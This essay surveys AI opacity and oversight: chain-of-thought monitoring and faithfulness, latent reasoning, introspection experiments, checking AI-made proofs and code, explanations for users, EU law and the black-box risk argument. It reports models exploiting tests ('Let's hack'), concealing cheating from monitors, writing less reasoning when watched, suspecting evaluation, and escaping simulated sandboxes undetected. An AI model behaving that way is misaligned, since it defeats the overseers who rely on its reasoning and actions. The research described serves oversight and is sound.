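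The second reason follows from how transformers work. Information passes from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can return to an earlier layer only through a written token. In a model with 100 layers, a calculation can therefore pass through at most 100 layers in sequence before the model writes a token. That token then enters at the first layer, and the calculation can continue through all 100 layers again. After 1,000 tokens, the longest possible sequence is 100,000 layers. If a task needs more sequential steps than the layers provide, some intermediate results have to appear in the text. People can usually read them because the model learned to use words from human writing, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

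Researchers can test how much a model relies on its written reasoning by interfering with that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists methods that Lanham and colleagues developed, such as removing the reasoning, adding mistakes to it, rewording it or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model may not have needed it.

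*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) uses a version of this method to compare easy tasks with hard ones. Jia and Mu took problems that small open models had solved correctly, altered one step of the written reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases for school mathematics, 22.3% for knowledge questions and 40.9% for a set of hard reasoning tasks.

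That comparison mixed the difficulty of the task with the kind of error, because only the school mathematics problems had altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore tried verbal errors in school mathematics and numerical errors in multi-step arithmetic from the hard set. The verbal errors led to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time, and the numerical errors did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. The text the model had written did much more to determine its answer on hard tasks than on tasks that were easy for it, where the text had little effect and was therefore a poor guide to how the model got the answer.

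Even on the hard set, Gemma recovered from the error more often than not, and in 37.4% of cases it did so without comment. A model trained specifically to reason followed the planted errors less often than Gemma. The experiment shows only that the text influences the answer. Other influences may be missing from the text, as the hints were. And since Jia and Mu measure difficulty relative to the model, a more capable model will find more tasks easy and need to write out its reasoning for fewer of them.

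### Reading the reasoning for signs of trouble

Korbak and colleagues argue that readable reasoning gives safety researchers an unusual opportunity. A second program can read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious actions so that people can block or review them before they do harm. When models have exploited a flaw in a test, their reasoning has often made this explicit, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Researchers have also used chains of thought to find faults in their own tests and early signs of unwanted goals. A model's reasoning can also show that its answers are misleading. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than an earlier Claude model to produce outputs that were misleading in light of its own chain of thought.

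Such a monitor doesn't need a complete explanation to catch a plan to sabotage a program. The case for monitoring is strongest for the gravest harms. A sophisticated cyberattack, for example, probably takes a lot of planning, and the model would have to do some of it in writing. For simpler actions, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks.

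The opportunity also depends on how companies build their models. They train reasoning models mainly to get the final answer right, which doesn't specifically reward reasoning that people can follow. Training that penalises bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. Even training on the answers alone may affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results and sometimes go back to an earlier version if the reasoning has become harder to follow. They don't think companies should always put preserving written reasoning first, because some kinds of training on it might make models much safer.

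*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a low-effort method in which another language model scores each chain of thought for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and for coverage, meaning whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. These scores can show that a model has started to skip steps. They are less useful when a chain of thought is clear and contains enough reasoning to reach the answer but leaves out the model's real motive.

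### How long the reasoning will stay readable

In *Loss of Oversight* (UK AISI, May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities. They concluded that current oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode, absent effective intervention". They identified more than twenty ways this could happen, and found that newer methods, including those that read a model's activations, were not yet mature enough to compensate.

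The finding is about the future. UK AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes existing methods as largely working well on today's systems. In a personal introduction to *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor (2026) calls present oversight "Not great, not terrible" and suggests that people may be seeing an easy version of the problem. The report's likelihood estimates cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research.

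The experts disagreed about whether *latent reasoning* will replace written reasoning. In a latent-reasoning model, activations from the later layers go back into the earlier ones without first being turned into words, so the model can carry out many steps without writing anything down. Such designs are attractive because a model that reasons in text discards most of what it has computed at each step. One token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers.

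Text has commercial advantages too. Developers can train a model on all the tokens of an existing document at once, whereas latent steps have to run one after another. They also read their models' reasoning to find out why a product fails. Whether these advantages will outweigh the loss of information is an unsettled engineering question. The answer matters a great deal because UK AISI regards text-based reasoning as one of the strongest sources of oversight now available. The experts also disagreed about how far models use concepts that people lack. Such concepts would make latent reasoning harder to translate.

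Even without a new architecture, models are already doing more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by how long a person typically needs for tasks that a model gets right half the time with no written reasoning. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, the figure was about three minutes, and it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later the same year, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved so many of the tasks, and the true figure could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. The researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach thirty by the end of the decade.

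This weakens the argument from necessity but does not refute it. A plan that would take a skilled person weeks still seems to need written reasoning, but a plan that would take half an hour may not.

In December 2026 UK AISI published its own measurements in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical version, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to a Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model.

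The institute also tested what happens when a monitor can see only a model's actions. It asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of the runs. When it tried, it escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Those undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that took the most complicated actions. Because the researchers asked for the attempts, the test measures ability and doesn't measure how often a model would try by itself.

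In another test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model can consider this possibility without being convinced of it, and in these cases the suspicion was correct. But it weakens the evidence from tests, since a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers also learn about such suspicions mostly from the written reasoning, so if a later model mentioned tests in only 5% of runs, they would have to find out whether it suspected tests less often or just wrote about them less.

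AI companies have also found their newer models harder to monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind found this with Gemini 4 Argon, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying it takes the decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability "very seriously". OpenAI relies mainly on the model's alignment to prevent harm and treats monitoring as an additional safeguard. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning, but has seen no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

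### Training models to write informative reasoning

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. Ordinary training shapes a chain of thought to produce good answers, regardless of whether it informs a reader. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for containing information about the output that follows.

For each question, the model writes several chains of thought z₁, z₂ and so on, each followed by an output. The reward for one chain depends on

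log [ p(output given its own chain) / average of p(output given each chain) ]

which they divide by the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 on average across all of them. The ratio is then 4, and the chain earns a positive reward. If the output is equally likely whichever chain comes before it, the ratio is 1, the logarithm is zero and the chain has told the reader nothing about what the model will do. The training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also limits changes in which outputs follow from a given chain, so that the model can't easily earn rewards by giving words private meanings.

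Anwar and colleagues tried this on an open OpenAI model that they had first trained to shorten its reasoning. That earlier training had lowered the model's average score for legibility and coverage on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

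They then tested a small model they had trained to conceal its cheating on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer chains of thought alone produced very little of this improvement. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. Text can also predict an output very well without revealing the motive for it, so the method may help some kinds of monitoring more than others.

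### Asking a model what is going on inside it

Even if models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people can still ask them about it. But language models are trained on many descriptions of inner life and can produce similar ones without examining their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets out four conditions for a genuine report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have worked out its state by reading its own earlier text. It must also have registered the state internally before putting it into words, a condition Lindsey could test only indirectly.

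Lindsey's 2025 experiments at Anthropic met the first two requirements by planting a thought in the model. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when the prompt asked about a word such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words to get the pattern for that word, and then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best layer and strength. It reported noticing the injection before it had written the word, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

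In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied that it had detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey didn't mention injections and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. Even in successful trials, the model often described how the thought felt, and nobody could check those descriptions.

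In another experiment, on intentions, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model's reports about its intentions therefore depend partly on its earlier activations, and someone who alters those activations can also alter the reports.

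Later studies suggest that simple questions can underestimate this ability. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues planted concepts in an earlier part of a conversation with Qwen-32B, an open model. By default, the model detected them only 0.3% of the time. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its activations showed signs of detection even when it denied noticing anything, but these signs faded in the last layers. The model was less good at identifying which of nine concepts it had received, and its reports carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and found that success also depends on the concept. Models detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the other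 258 less often.

These rates are too low for a safety check, and false alarms could far outnumber true reports. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involved an internal state worth knowing about, and the model reported it 20% of the time. Then 100,000 conversations would produce 20 true reports and perhaps as many as 3,000 false ones. Noticing a planted concept is also much simpler than explaining a decision. And the models in all of these experiments had no reason to conceal what they noticed, unlike the model that Anthropic had trained to hide its planted aim.

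## Using results that nobody has followed

A user who can't trust a model's account of its reasoning may still be able to check its answer. But many of the questions people most want to ask an advanced AI have answers that are hard to check.

### Cheap tests and missing ones

Someone can factorise 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order, and will succeed with the twenty-third, 83. Confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the number. If the two primes have 300 digits each, trying primes in order would take more than 10²⁹⁵ attempts, while multiplying them by the school method takes about 90,000 small multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly. The multiplication doesn't show how a machine found the factors, but it works just as well if the machine guessed or is deceptive.

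Some problems need a cleverer test. Suppose an AI proposes the cheapest set of roads that connects a group of towns, which computer scientists call a minimum spanning tree. A checker can compare each road the AI left out with the roads on the proposed route between the same two towns. If the omitted road is cheaper than at least one of them, swapping the two would save money, so the proposal is wrong. If no such swap exists, the proposal is the cheapest possible. For example, if three towns are joined by roads costing 3, 4 and 5, a network that uses the 3 and the 5 fails the test because the 4 could replace the 5.

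For decades, computer scientists could check such a network faster than they could provably find one, at least with methods that only compare costs and make no random choices. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* describes methods of this kind that check a network in time proportional to the number of roads. A method that makes random choices could already find the network that fast, but nobody knew whether a method without random choices could.

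Advice about pensions has no comparable test. If an AI recommends raising the retirement age by two years, the effects will take decades to appear, recessions will obscure them, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, a laboratory that lets an AI choose one of ten projects learns how that project went, but not whether another would have gone better. A long plan can also fail even if each step looks sensible, because the steps depend on one another and on how other people respond. Critics can search such advice for flaws and reject it if they find a serious one. But if the adviser is more capable than its critics, their failure to find a flaw is only weak evidence that the advice is good.

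### Mathematics without readers

Mathematicians can check even very long proofs by writing them in a formal language such as Lean. A small program, Lean's kernel, then checks every step, as Rocq does for Claude's proofs about software. A person who trusts the kernel has to read only the theorem and its definitions. According to The Next Web, the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, argues that the ability to check formal proofs automatically attracts technology companies to mathematics. Informal proofs are riskier. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a press report that journal editors are receiving large numbers of plausible AI-generated proofs with errors that mathematicians find hard to spot.

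The largest formal proof so far concerns groups, which are collections of symmetries such as the 24 rotations of a cube. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, and about 100 mathematicians spent decades proving that they had a complete list of these. Their proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The Lean version has 43.1 million lines, or nearly 2,900 for every page of the original.

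In this case people had understood the argument, at least piece by piece, before the machines checked it, but their understanding had gaps. Most of the errors the work exposed were minor, such as mistakes in tables, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they had to prove another way. Mathematicians had relied on the classification for years anyway. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat its history as a case study of trust and consensus in mathematics.

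For the newest results, mathematicians have a proof before they understand it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, whose original version describes how closely the prime numbers follow a simple statistical pattern. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to explain the proof's ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

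Aaronson, a computer scientist, also reports that nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have been withdrawn. But checking a proof in Lean is less secure than checking a multiplication. Past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false, though he sees no sign that this is happening. A check is independent of the prover's motives only if the checker has no flaws that the prover could exploit.

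A smaller case shows what catching up involves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly any human had understood any of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. When asked what one central component was supposed to guarantee, OpenAI's model Astra pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. Moshkovitz called the construction "some alien craziness" but thought people could learn a lot from it, and suspected that a more natural proof exists.

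An expert could therefore start to understand the proof within a day, but only by using an AI to interpret an AI's work. The circularity is limited because the Lean certificate establishes that the theorem is true whether or not the interpretation is right, so a bad interpretation would only waste the reader's time.

People have gone further with the problem of connecting towns. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that finds the cheapest network in time proportional to the number of roads, without random choices. They say the main ideas came entirely from AI "with minimal human intellectual intervention" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). They then verified, simplified and clarified the work. The best earlier method was slower only by a factor that stays below 5 for any network anyone could build, so the practical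 gain is small and most of the value lies in the ideas. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem by other researchers who also used AI for some of their proofs, already cites the result.

The road-network paper is good evidence that people can understand an AI's ideas when they put in the work, but weaker evidence that they can keep up. If each of OpenAI's 372 results took three experts a month, the whole set would take 93 person-years. The world's mathematicians could easily do that much work once, but they would fall behind if such releases became routine.

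Many mathematicians think that a proof nobody understands doesn't serve the purpose of mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution, often for years, until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce true statements too fast for anyone to do this, and that students will lose problems they could have learned from. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston making the same point in 1994, that what mathematicians produce is human understanding.

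Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, gives an example of what people learn from a problem they fail to solve. At about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. Gowers found that repeatedly taking gaps between nth powers always ends in a constant, 1 × 2 × … × n. This didn't prove the theorem, but it made later lessons on polynomials much easier to understand. Yet *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) objects to making understanding the main aim for everyone, because some mathematicians want it chiefly as a means of solving problems, and a machine that solves the problems removes much of their reason to understand.

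### What a code reviewer still understands

In software, people ordinarily use results that nobody has followed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and engineers increasingly direct the work and review the results. A mathematician may go back to an AI's proof because the goal is to understand it, but an engineer usually wants a program that works and has little reason to study it once it seems to work. Formal proofs cover a growing amount of code, but most programs still depend on tests and on somebody reading the changes.

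A good code reviewer knows what a change is for, which other parts of the program it touches and what the tests cover, but may not know why the code was written that way or what its writer considered and rejected. Suppose an AI has to write a function that gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but it writes the condition as "more than 50". The function will pass tests with orders of £20 and £80 and fail only at exactly £50. A person writing that line would have had to choose between the two conditions, while a reviewer has to notice that there was a choice.

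Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured part of what people lose when they rely on AI. They asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, then quizzed them on it. Developers with an AI assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for those who wrote the code themselves, and the largest difference was on questions about finding errors. People who had asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had only handed over the work. Because the experiment tested people learning something new, it may exaggerate the loss for engineers who review code in a system they know well, but the result is more worrying for the engineers who will replace them and have to learn that system.

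Reviewing also gets harder if training rewards a model for satisfying reviewers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the model was trained with a common method based on human approval, the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 18.3 percentage points on programming tasks and by 24.1 points on questions about a long text. The model had not become better at programming, but its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that the reviewers wrote.

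AI can help with the reviewing too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to criticise code. For naturally occurring mistakes in code written by a model, people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, so somebody still had to judge each complaint. That is usually easier than finding the bug, because a good complaint names an input that makes the program fail, and the reviewer can try it.

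### Whether explanations help users

Most people who use AI are not professional reviewers. A doctor or a loan officer sees a recommendation, perhaps with reasons, and has to decide whether to follow it. If the reasons help them notice when the AI is wrong, users could do without a complete account of how it works.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when an AI model is wrong. The 457 hospital clinicians in the study diagnosed patients who had acute breathing failure, and were right 73.0% of the time without help. A good AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray behind its prediction. Models with a deliberate bias, such as overdiagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by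 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. That 2.2-point difference could easily be chance. The biased models often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians but mostly didn't.

Explanations can even make errors harder to see. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some could see how the formula weighted each fact about an apartment, while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw a short formula were better at guessing its predictions. But when the formula badly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as a small one with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them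 from how odd the apartment was.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using an AI about as accurate as its users. People did better with the AI than alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

In the exceptions, the explanation made the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, but in hard ones, where tracing a proposed route took much less effort than finding one, they made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Fok and Weld argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023),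 that an explanation helps a person decide well only if it lets them verify the answer. Highlighting on an X-ray, for example, shows which areas influenced a model's diagnosis but gives a doctor no way to confirm it.

Debate between models may help people get more out of explanations when nobody can check the answer directly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers about a story that the human judge could not read. The models could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. Each model does some of the checking by pointing out what the other omits. But the story contained the right answer, and the judge could rely on the verified quotations. A debate about the retirement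 age would give the judge less evidence that could be verified with certainty.

### What European law entitles people to

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, must design them so that the organisations that use them (deployers) can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks. The people who oversee such a system must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, though the experiments on clinicians suggest that this is hard to achieve.

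Deployers that use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

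Neither duty requires anyone to trace what happened inside a network. A bank could describe the role its model played and name the applicant's debts as a main element of the refusal without knowing how the model combined them with the other information. That may be enough for the applicant, who mainly wants to know whether the bank has its facts right and what to change.

European data protection law already goes somewhat further for fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

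Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, thinks such rights matter more with AI than they used to. The university's *Rational Opacity* sets out his view that human institutions were always opaque, but that a person could question a flawed human judgement and, with persistence, overturn it. A system that makes millions of decisions a day may be too fast for any appeals process to keep up. Marwala therefore wants regulators equipped to audit the decision-making process, as well as explanations for the people affected. Users also have responsibilities. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that relying on an unpredictable system may be negligent if the user can foresee that it could do harm.

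### Losing interest, or dividing the labour

People may stop asking for explanations of AI, and a right to an explanation would then be of little use to them. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL raised this possibility in a 2026 editorial in *Science*. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) summarises their argument as a warning that time is running out to keep AI intelligible to people. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, Horvitz and West expect AI systems that help design other AI systems to improve while people's insight into them shrinks. They also expect AI agents that talk mostly to each other to drift away from language people can follow. They describe a subtler danger too, "that we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

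Horvitz and West think partial understanding of a system is useful, particularly when it reveals a risk early. They don't ask for a complete account of every system, but they want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations that people can examine.

Their prediction that people will lose interest in understanding is still hard to test. Mathematicians remain interested. More than 7,200 people signed the Fields medallists' declaration within five days, and experts began trying to read OpenAI's proofs the night they came out. But mathematicians chose a profession devoted to understanding. The developers who handed their work to an AI assistant and scored 50% on the quiz may be more typical of people who only need a result.

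The usual answer to Horvitz and West is that people have always depended on things they don't understand. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues this in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and no individual could absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups, even though people wrote all of it. On this view, expertise is selective, and a formally verified proof from a machine is one more tool. Schliesser (2026) gives a precedent from physics in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, where he describes researchers relying on simulations that were in practice too complex to follow. The philosopher John Hardwig made the same point about depending on other people in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), citing a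 physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone.

The comparison is fair for verified proofs but holds less well elsewhere, because in Hardwig's example somebody understood each part and had a reputation to lose if it was wrong. A reader who doubted a measurement could ask the person who made it, or a rival who knew how. When an AI does the work and nobody follows it, there may be no such person to ask. Lean's kernel can still check a proof, and physicists could compare their simulations with experiments. Someone who gets pension advice from an AI has neither check and has to rely on the AI's record. That record may well be excellent, but the AI will have earned most of it on questions where the right answer was soon known.

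## Whether opacity makes powerful AI dangerous

A good track record is less reassuring when a single new failure could be a disaster. Many people who worry about advanced AI think its opacity makes such a failure more likely. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that many of the risks of generative AI arise because nobody understands how it works. Others reply that people routinely manage opaque things, including each other.

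### The argument from powerful black boxes

A short version of the worry comes from AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, give it four premises. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.)

1. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms.
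2. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting random ones towards the behaviour they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms that the systems end up using.
3. Systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have consequences that nobody wanted.
4. If such systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic.

Grace and colleagues also list two counterarguments. Developing technology without understanding it may not be so rare, since drug development seems to involve a lot of trial and error. And the argument's conclusion is only that AI is riskier than other technologies, which doesn't make the risk large. If an ordinary technology had a one in a billion chance of destroying humanity, a technology a hundred times riskier would still have only a one in ten million chance.

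The argument also needs a premise missing from the list, that people would not find and correct the faults in time. Manufacturers sell faulty products every year, and most of the faults do limited harm because somebody notices and the company recalls the product. A powerful AI could do many things nobody wanted without causing a catastrophe if people caught each mistake while it was small.

If faults in a very powerful AI system would go uncorrected, that is dangerous whether or not earlier inventors understood their inventions. The history of technology therefore matters less here, but it is still useful evidence about how people have kept opaque things safe and whether the same methods would work for AI.

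Developers largely don't understand the mechanisms of their AI systems. Researchers can explain only some of what a trained network does, and usually only after the fact.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieves pain until John Vane discovered the main mechanism in 1971. The philosopher Alex John London used aspirin as an example in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), which defends opaque AI tools in medicine. London argued that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why, and that their theories about why have often been wrong. On this view, hospitals should care more about whether a tool has proved accurate in careful tests than about whether anyone can explain it.

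A heart treatment from the 1980s supports London's argument. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. But when researchers later compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking the placebo. Doctors had drawn the wrong conclusion from a partial understanding of the mechanism, and researchers found the error by comparing death rates, which didn't require understanding the mechanism.

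Thalidomide is evidence for the other side. A German company sold it from 1957 as a sedative that seemed unusually safe. Taken early in pregnancy, it caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in 1961. Nobody had properly tested it for this effect, and researchers did not identify the protein responsible until 2010. A chemist who knew how the drug acts in an embryo could have warned against taking it in pregnancy before any babies were harmed.

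Trials work well for most drugs because a pill acts the same whether or not someone is testing it. The patients in a trial also resemble later patients if the researchers choose them well. Harm usually comes to one patient at a time, and a doctor who notices it can stop the treatment. Even so, if none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. That risk may be acceptable when the side effect is a rash, but not when an AI system could cause a catastrophe the first time it fails.

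London's defence is therefore convincing for a tool that reads X-rays in a hospital that has tested it on its own patients, but much less so for an AI that acts on its own in many settings and may detect when it is being tested, a kind of system London was not considering.

Drugs show that people have not always understood what they make, so Amodei goes too far in calling ignorance of how AI works "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A footnote to his essay lists economies and human brain development among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail, and can sometimes control. There is no close precedent for a product that is as opaque as a new drug and can also make plans.

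### How people manage people and animals

Opacity alone does not make something dangerous. The human brain, as MIRI notes, is mostly a black box, yet airlines trust pilots with hundreds of lives without tracing the circuits in their brains.

Trusting people without understanding their brains isn't reckless, partly because people are alike. An airline has employed thousands of pilots and knows roughly what they want, what tires them and how they behave under stress. A trained network may not share these traits, even if it has learned to write as people do, though an accurate brain emulation might. People also depend on one another, so an employee who steals may lose their salary, their reputation and possibly their freedom. And one person can do only so much harm before others, who are about as capable, step in.

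Another protection is that people's faults are mostly independent. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and each has a 1% chance of being seriously dishonest. It should expect about ten dishonest employees among 990 colleagues who might notice them. If the company replaces all of them with 1,000 copies of one AI model that has a 1% chance of having a harmful aim, the expected number of harmful workers is still ten. But there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000, so the company can no longer rely on most of its workers to catch the rest.

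Copies also have an advantage, because what the company learns about one applies to the others. Unlike an employer with its staff, the company can study a model for months before using it widely, and can fix every copy by fixing the model.

People understand animals less well than they understand each other, but they have more power over animals. A fence protects a zookeeper whether or not the tiger means well. Dogs are a closer comparison with AI. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by choosing which animals had puppies, which is more like training a neural network than designing a machine. The breeders knew nothing about neurons, but they had thousands of years, and a dog that turned out badly could hurt only a few people.

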